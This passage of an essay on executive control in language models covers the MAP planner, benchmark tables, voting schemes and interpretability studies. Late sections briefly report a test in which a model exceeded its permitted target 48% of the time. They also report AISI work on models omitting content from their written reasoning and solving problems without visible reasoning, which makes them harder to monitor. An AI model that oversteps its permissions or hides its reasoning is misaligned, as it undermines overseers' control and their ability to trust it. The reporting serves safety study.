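
0 can't move until 1 and 2 are out of the way, so the task decomposer sets the subgoal of having 0 in A and both other numbers in B. The actor then has two valid moves, 2 to B and 2 to C. If it suggested moving 1, the monitor would reject the move because 1 isn't at the end of its list. Moving 2 to B would block 1, even though 2 belongs there in the subgoal. The search can find this out by looking one move further.

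The actor can propose moving 1 to B after "2 to C", which leaves the system one move from the subgoal, or moving 1 to C after "2 to B", which leaves it three moves away. A good evaluator would therefore choose "2 to C". After two more moves, the orchestrator signals that the subgoal has been reached, and the code makes the final goal the new target.

The evaluator is less reliable than this suggests. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a scoring rule. The rule it generated adds up, for each number, the distance between its current and target positions in a list, plus a penalty if the number is in the wrong list. GPT-4's response also included the false claim that the rule never overestimates the number of moves left. With a penalty of p, the state one move from the subgoal and the state three moves away both score 1 + p. The code breaks ties at random, so MAP could choose the worse first move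 even if every module followed its instructions perfectly.

### Results on planning tasks

A longer version of the paper, *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), compares MAP with five other ways of using GPT-4. In the simplest, the model receives only the problem. In two others, the prompt also includes solved examples, either alone or with written reasoning (chain of thought). In multi-agent debate, several copies of the model respond to one another's answers. Tree of thought searches over possible steps, but has no task decomposer or separate monitor.

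The route tasks use a building described in text. In the last two, the model is given a solved route problem and then told that a door has moved or the rewards have changed. PlanBench is a collection of planning problems. Its Logistics problems involve delivering packages, and its Mystery Blocksworld problems are block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replace the usual terms. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

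| Task | Problem only | Examples | Chain of thought | Debate | Tree of thought | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 42 | 25 | 6 | 74 |
| Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Route to the largest reward | 54 | 91 | 91 | 73 | 55 | 100 |
| Shortest route, four steps | 20 | 42 | 47 | 39 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after a door moves | 54 | 38 | 69 | 38 | 33 | 85 |
| Route after rewards change | 31 | 54 | 54 | 46 | 36 | 48 |
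| PlanBench Logistics | 7 | 12 | 17 | 16.2 | – | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 7.3 | – | 27.4 |

On smaller sets of PlanBench problems, tree of thought solved 10.4% of Logistics and 0.6% of Mystery Blocksworld, against 53.3% and 35% for MAP.

MAP made no invalid moves on the Tower of Hanoi with three or four disks. The four-disk problems were a limited test of out-of-distribution generalisation, because the examples in the prompts had only three disks. MAP did much better on them than the alternatives, but still failed on three-quarters.

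The route problems with changed rewards are among the closest to a test of executive function, because the model has to abandon a goal that was previously correct. MAP solved 48% of them, and GPT-4 solved 54% in a single call with examples. The test had only 13 problems, so the difference means little, but MAP's lack of an advantage is a poor result for a system modeled on the PFC.

StrategyQA consists of general questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. MAP got 87.7% right, chain of thought 84.7% and people 87.0%. The test had 100 questions, so MAP's lead over chain of thought is about three questions.

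In the transfer tests, the examples in the prompts came from a different task. With examples from a small building and tests on a larger one, MAP solved 80% of the problems and chain of thought solved 65%. With examples from the Tower of Hanoi, MAP solved 6.6% of Mystery Blocksworld and the single-call methods solved none. But MAP solved 8.2% of Mystery Blocksworld with no examples, so the Hanoi examples probably didn't help. The 6.6% is better evidence that MAP can work despite unhelpful examples than that it transfers knowledge between tasks.

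### Which modules mattered

The ablations used the three-disk puzzle. MAP's score fell from 74% to 50% without the task decomposer, to 32% without the search and to 27% without the monitor. Without the monitor, 31% of the proposed moves were invalid.

The last two scores are below the 46% that GPT-4 achieved in one call with examples. Splitting a plan into separate calls therefore seems to lower performance, and the search and the monitor have to make up for the loss. One likely reason is that each cycle receives the current state and the subgoal but not the moves so far, so no module can detect that the plan has returned to an earlier state. In a run where MAP failed on six of 24 problems, it revisited a state in five of them. The monitor, predictor and orchestrator made no mistakes in that run, and the errors came from the other three modules.

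The task decomposer's prompt explained a standard strategy for the puzzle, which could have given MAP an unfair advantage, so the researchers gave the other methods the same explanation. Chain of thought rose from 42% to 50%, while GPT-4 with plain examples stayed at 46%, so the explanation accounts for only a small part of the difference between MAP and these methods.

MAP also did well without its task decomposer or search. With neither, it solved about twice as many four-step problems as chain of thought on the shortest-route task, and it also solved Mystery Blocksworld problems. Proposing and checking one step at a time seems to have been enough for much of the gain.

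### Division of labour or extra computation

The table shows the average cost of a three-disk problem. The cached version of MAP reuses earlier answers when a prompt repeats.

| Method | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, one call | 1 | 811 | 190 | 46 |
| Chain of thought | 1 | 1,310 | 422 | 42 |
| Tree of thought | 46 | 26,650 | 7,524 | 6 |
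| MAP | 149 | 109,090 | 14,544 | 74 |
| MAP, cached | 42 | 47,242 | 2,766 | 77 |

Extra calls alone can't explain MAP's success, since tree of thought made slightly more calls than cached MAP and did far worse. More search didn't always help either. In a separate test, the score rose from 55% when looking one step ahead to 72% with two steps, then fell to 69% with three, even though the third step increased the number of calls by half.

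But the comparison lacks an important baseline, in which GPT-4 writes several complete plans and a program picks one that obeys the rules and reaches the goal. Cached MAP produces as much text as about 14 such plans. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, three attempts would solve 84% of the problems (1 − 0.54³). The true figure would be lower, because some puzzles are harder than others and attempts at the same puzzle therefore aren't independent. Still, a method without brain-inspired modules might have matched MAP while producing less text.

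This baseline is especially relevant because the monitor accounted for about half of MAP's output tokens, yet in this puzzle it only had to apply two simple rules, which a few lines of code could do without error. A language model is more useful as a monitor when the rules are hard to write down.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled for computation by giving a single model and teams of copies of that model the same total number of tokens for reasoning. The main team had a planner that split the question into steps, workers that each handled one step, and a final copy that combined their results. The single model matched or beat the teams on questions that require several facts, except when the limit was 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and the main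 team 37.6%.

Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can see, and M the messages that the team passes on. Since the team produces M from C, C has at least as much mutual information with Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

For a model that makes perfect use of its context, a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a model handles a long or confusing context badly, and GPT-4's imaginary doors may be an example of such a failure. They didn't test MAP, and an answer to a general question is harder to check than a move in a puzzle. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against splitting up a problem than against monitoring the solution.

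### A million moves without an error

Solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 18.2% of eight-disk problems and that its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that such failures reflect the length of the answer more than a lack of planning. In a preliminary test, several models wrote short programs that correctly solve the puzzle with 15 disks. A simple rule determines every move in the standard puzzle, so a tall tower mainly tests whether a system can follow a procedure without error.

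Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took that test to an extreme. Their system, MAKER, solved a 20-disk tower in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length. Each call received the strategy, the current state and the previous move, and had to produce only the next move and the resulting state. Several calls answered the same question until one answer led by k votes. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the chances of getting one step and all s steps right are:

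P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)
P(all) = P(step)ˢ

With p = 0.999, the chance of finishing 20 disks is practically zero without voting and about 99.9% when the winning answer must lead by three votes. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. To reduce shared errors, the system discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

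MAKER has no predictor, evaluator or task decomposer. Meyerson and colleagues avoided giving human-like roles to the calls to the language model, and every call had the same small task. Small steps and error correction were therefore enough for reliable execution. But the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so MAKER had nothing to plan. Although MAP's task decomposer also received a strategy, MAP had to choose its own moves.

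Both systems also keep each call's context short. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) suggests that this helps even on its own. Its models train on examples of planning and receive only the context needed for the next step. They solved an average of 92% of Tower of Hanoi problems with 1 to 15 disks, and most failures came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, irrelevant context makes errors more likely as a plan grows longer.

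### Whether newer models still need a planner

In a talk also titled *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Momennejad presented this research as a blueprint for future architectures with MAP's functions built in. Language models have since become much better at planning without such a redesign. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes MAP as a template with six modules and a reasoning model as a template with one.

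In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks much harder than PlanBench's. Some of the block puzzles had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had no tools or extra modules. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The best conventional planner, a program that searches for plans, solved 234, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names.

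Conventional planners run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of graphics processors. This is a practical reason to keep an external planner even when a model can plan without one.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Language-model agents translate a problem into a formal planning language and correct the translation, and a conventional planner then solves the problem. The table compares this system with the same models working alone on four sets of PlanBench problems.

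| Problems solved (%) | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash had almost nothing to gain from the planner. GPT-5.4 gained a great deal, but its scores without the planner are suspiciously low, averaging 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 77% without it. GPT-5.4 may have been running with little or no reasoning, in which case the planner was compensating for that setting rather than for a limit of the model.

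The system can also make a model perform worse. On long Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes through a corridor, it raised GPT-5 mini's score from about 13% to 34% but lowered the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. When the planner does help, most of the improvement comes from a conventional search algorithm, whereas in MAP the language model itself performs every function.

External control may still be useful for other jobs. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) observes that reasoning models now do part of the search themselves, while the programs around them increasingly enforce safety rules, store the state of a task and control access to tools. Storing state and enforcing rules are also executive functions in a broad sense, and MAP's program code and monitor performed them.

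A language model alone should struggle most in an unfamiliar environment, where it first has to discover the rules. *Tycho* (2026) tested this on the interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Its agents write a program that simulates the game, which an explicit planner can use to search for a good sequence of moves. In two of three designs, agents with such a simulation scored higher than an agent that reasoned directly, though each result comes from a single run. The planner contributed little, as only 0.2% to 5.9% of the agents' actions, depending on the design, matched a plan it had returned. The count excludes any search code the agents wrote themselves, so they may have done more explicit planning than these figures reflect.

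## Control learned by training instead of built in

The main rival to the argument for a prefrontal component holds that a network needs executive functions but no part designed to perform them, because training on enough varied problems produces the control those problems require. Without an external module, Gemini 3.1 Pro now solves more hard planning problems than the best conventional planner, and results like this support the rival view. Earlier small experiments also supported it by showing that tiny transformers can learn gating and that suitable training data can make a transformer systematic. In large language models, the proposed mechanism is that the model reasons in writing and reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

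### Written reasoning as working memory

A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it produces the next token. It can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 6 − 8 × 9. If it answers at once, it has to compute both products and the subtraction in one pass through the layers. If it first writes 102 and then 72, it can read both numbers back as input and only has to subtract.

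The text can also hold a goal. Once a model has written "first simplify the left side", those words can influence every later step, much as a pattern of prefrontal activity biases behaviour until a person reaches the goal. The context window holds far more than a person's working memory.

However, when the goal changes, the old rule stays in the context beside the new one, and attention has to favour the new one at every later token. A model can therefore perseverate, or keep following the old rule, even though the new rule is in its context.

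A large store also helps little unless the model writes the right things in it, checks them and drops a plan that isn't working. The rival view is that the model learns to do this in training.

### How reinforcement learning rewards control

Text written by people contains many examples of planning and checking, so a model that learns to predict text can already imitate both. Reinforcement learning then makes the useful habits more frequent. In a common method, the model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average:

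Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training then changes the weights θ in this direction:

Δθ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∂ log p(xᵢₜ) / ∂θ

Here p(xᵢₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t of attempt i. If one attempt in four is correct, that attempt scores 0.75 and the other three score −0.25 each. The update then pushes up the probability of every token in the correct attempt and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the others.

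This training does not require anyone to label which steps helped. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 95% of the time, it will solve the problem about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it also checks each step and repairs four out of five errors, it will get each step right 99% of the time and solve the problem about 82% of the time. Attempts that include checking earn more reward, so checking becomes more common. The same applies to writing a plan first or backtracking from a dead end. When DeepSeek trained a version of its R1 model this way, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, the model's answers grew longer and it began to re-examine its earlier steps.

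PBWM, the gated memory model, learns when to open a gate by comparing each reward with a prediction. A reasoning model learns what to write next in a similar way, but the equation above compares each reward with the group's average instead.

The method gives the same credit to every token in a successful attempt, including those in useless or mistaken steps. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Learned control is therefore likely to be strongest in those fields and weaker where nobody can quickly tell whether a plan was good.

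### The four deficits in late 2026

In 2020, Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio listed four weaknesses of deep networks: reasoning, systematicity, control in novel environments and abstract planning. Reasoning has improved the most visibly. In *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026), Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge produced the proof with the help of the company's model Claude.

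The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

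The Riemann proof, written in Lean, closely fits the 2020 paper's definition of reasoning. No model could have copied it from training data, because no earlier proof existed. The deficit in reasoning is gone, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about how well a model controls its own reasoning, because a mathematician took part and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Lean's checking replaces some of the monitoring that an executive would otherwise have to do.

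Systematicity is harder to judge because few combinations are certain to be new to a large model. Some of the best indirect evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning problems when random strings replaced all the names, showing that it could apply the rules to meaningless words.

An experiment by Sun, Lu and colleagues in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the right mix of training examples can improve this ability without a change in architecture. They trained small language models to combine two facts. Models that also practised retrieving single facts did better than models trained on the same number of examples of combining alone. The experiment used a lot of data, however, with about two million examples in each set of problems.

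Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, rose abruptly from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026). ARC Prize's score for Astra is lower and probably comes from a test that preserved less of the model's reasoning, but it is still about eight times Sol's.

An agent in a new environment also has to avoid using forbidden means to reach its goal. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test in response to an earlier incident and may have trained Astra on similar cases, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of restraint.

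In another test of inhibition, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, instructed models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but, much as with the long Stroop lists, still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

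Models have become much better at planning when someone else supplies the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 GPU and last up to 120 hours in total. The model therefore had to spread limited computation and time over many rounds of experiments and revise its plan after each result.

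The main measure compares how much computation an expert and a model need to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's processor time / model's processor time

At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models have thus become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their best results have improved more slowly.

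Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and supplied the research question. Models seem to be worse at choosing a question than at investigating one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Models also have difficulty judging other people's plans. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between the researchers themselves. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Still, both studies suggest that the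 remaining planning deficit is largely in deciding what is worth doing. LeCun's configurator was supposed to choose subgoals, and reasoning models now do much of that, but people usually still choose the final goal.

### Hard problems solved without visible reasoning

Models are quickly getting better at solving multi-step problems without writing anything down, which suggests that text is not their only working memory. AISI measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long they would take a strong competition student. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written reasoning, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had reached about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this kind of change as a safety concern, because people and other AI systems supervise a model partly by reading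 its reasoning.

One possible explanation for the jump from six minutes to 40 is a change in architecture. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that Astra runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, as the Tiny Recursive Model does. Such a loop would let a model take more steps before it writes anything. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the longest chain of operations in current leading models, including Astra, is less than twice as long as in GPT-4, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, which introduces and translates Raschka's article. An increase that small probably can't explain the whole jump.

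Practice may explain more of why stronger models write less. Raschka argues that they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often, so they need fewer tokens. In the GPT-5.6 family, for example, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. In Miller and Cohen's theory, practice makes controlled behaviour automatic. A model that has solved millions of problems in writing may likewise learn to do in one forward pass the steps it used to write out.

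Hidden reasoning is therefore evidence that control can happen outside written text. It also slightly supports the idea that training produces control, because a model that answers without writing has no notes to rely on. But a mathematics problem with one answer is a narrow test, because it doesn't require a model to drop a rule halfway through or return to a goal after an interruption. Written text may still be essential for those tasks.

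### Modules that form during training

If training produces executive control, researchers should be able to find signs of it inside a network. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for a division of labour in six open-weight models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain.

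Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer:

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activity in each version of the problem, and L measures how strongly the model's output favors the original answer over the alternative. If a neuron's activity is 0.9 in one version and 0.4 in the other, and the slope ∂L/∂z is 2, the neuron's attribution is 1.

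For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons. The average overlap between these sets was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they replaced the activity of one task's top neurons, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in different domains. GPT-2, which was too weak to solve the reasoning tasks, had only a broad split between language and everything else. The finer division therefore seems to depend on a model's ability to do the tasks, not just on the tasks' vocabulary.

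The models had no built-in modules for these domains. Han and colleagues suggest that separate groups of neurons form because they keep different computations from interfering, both during training and while the model works on a problem. Mittal and colleagues had found that training often failed to give each rule its own module, but separating broad domains is a much looser requirement.

It is far less clear that the models have a control system. In people, formal reasoning draws on the multiple-demand network, the frontal and parietal areas active in many demanding tasks. Han and colleagues' formal reasoning tasks did not include inhibiting a response or switching between rules. A general controller should also matter in every domain, so the small effects across domains are little evidence of one.

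But the method could easily miss a controller. The two versions of a problem usually come with the same instruction, so a neuron that represents only the instruction would be equally active in both. Its attribution would be zero, however much the answer depended on it. The method also covers only feed-forward neurons, whereas the gating in small transformers happened in attention. A better search for control would keep the problem the same and change the instruction, for example from reading a word to naming its colour.

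In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) removed parts of Llama 2 and two related models to see which datasets each part mattered for, and linked the datasets to the skills they require. The skills formed clusters, but these did not match psychologists' categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition. Further training only the parts linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over training the same number of randomly chosen parts, and training all the parts worked best.

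The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bhandari and colleagues worked with larger blocks of weights. Han and colleagues found that neurons for different domains sit side by side in the same layers, so removing a whole block would affect several domains at once. The Llama 2 models are also older and weaker, and the GPT-2 results suggest that the division becomes clearer as models become more capable.

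Sun and colleagues come closest to separating control from knowledge. They broke a model's activity down into many simple features, only a few of which are active at a time, and grouped features that respond to similar tasks. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, this gave 270 groups, and altering a group tended to change the output in the direction its label predicted. They then compared normal answers with four kinds of failure. They class hallucination and bias as failures of representation, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and failing to refuse a harmful request as failures of behavioural control. The pattern of disturbed groups differed between the two classes.

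For a model that usually helps, refusing a request resembles overriding a strong response, so refusal is a promising place to look for learned control. But several separate processes could produce the same result as a single controller. So far, these studies are good evidence that training creates specialised parts, but they only weakly support calling one of those parts an executive.

### Whether the surrounding system is the executive

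A defender of the prefrontal argument can reply that the leading systems already have an executive component that people built. A reasoning model runs in a loop that feeds its own text back to it, and an agent also has software that stores notes, runs tools and returns the results. In TasteVal, the models could keep notes and manage their experiments through a command line, while other programs enforced the rules. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose when the software preserved more of a model's reasoning. Written reasoning inside such a loop is an executive mechanism if the term covers any part that sets what the others do for the current task.

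TasteVal partly tests how much the software contributes. Most of the 20 models used the same general kind of agent program, and all used the same coding agent, yet the newer models did far better. Differences between the models must explain most of that progress. The experiment doesn't show that a model could manage without the software, and for work lasting several days it almost certainly couldn't, just as a person would struggle without notes.

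The software is also much simpler than most of the proposed executive modules. It stores text and calls the model again, but the model determines what to write, which experiment to run and when to stop it. In the Modular Agentic Planner, by contrast, the program fixed the order of proposing, checking and predicting. The evidence against designing the controller's decisions by hand is therefore stronger than the evidence against giving a network a memory and a loop.

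In 2021, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton denied that scale was enough. Developers have since scaled up their models, but they have also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which biases a model towards sequences of steps that work. The success of reasoning models therefore doesn't show that scale was enough, and both sides can cite it as support.

### Data and learning after training

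A network that succeeds after vast amounts of training doesn't necessarily generalise efficiently. A built-in bias may still help when examples are scarce. Rougier and colleagues' gate and the Emergent Symbol Binding Network's divided memory both helped in this way in small networks.

TasteVal complicates this reply, because its models learned from a limited number of experiments on problems with no published solutions, and the best one needed less computation than experts did. The models learned efficiently within a task, but they had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and many practice problems. The result therefore doesn't establish how efficiently they acquired this ability, or whether a dedicated executive part would have reduced the data they needed.

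Learning after deployment is also still limited. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each problem, and every run started afresh. A human expert would do better on the sixth attempt than on the first. An agent could keep notes between runs, but a language model with fixed weights has to read them and apply the new rule deliberately each time, until its developers train it again. Miller and Cohen's traveller in England no longer has to be so deliberate after enough street crossings, because the procedure becomes a habit.
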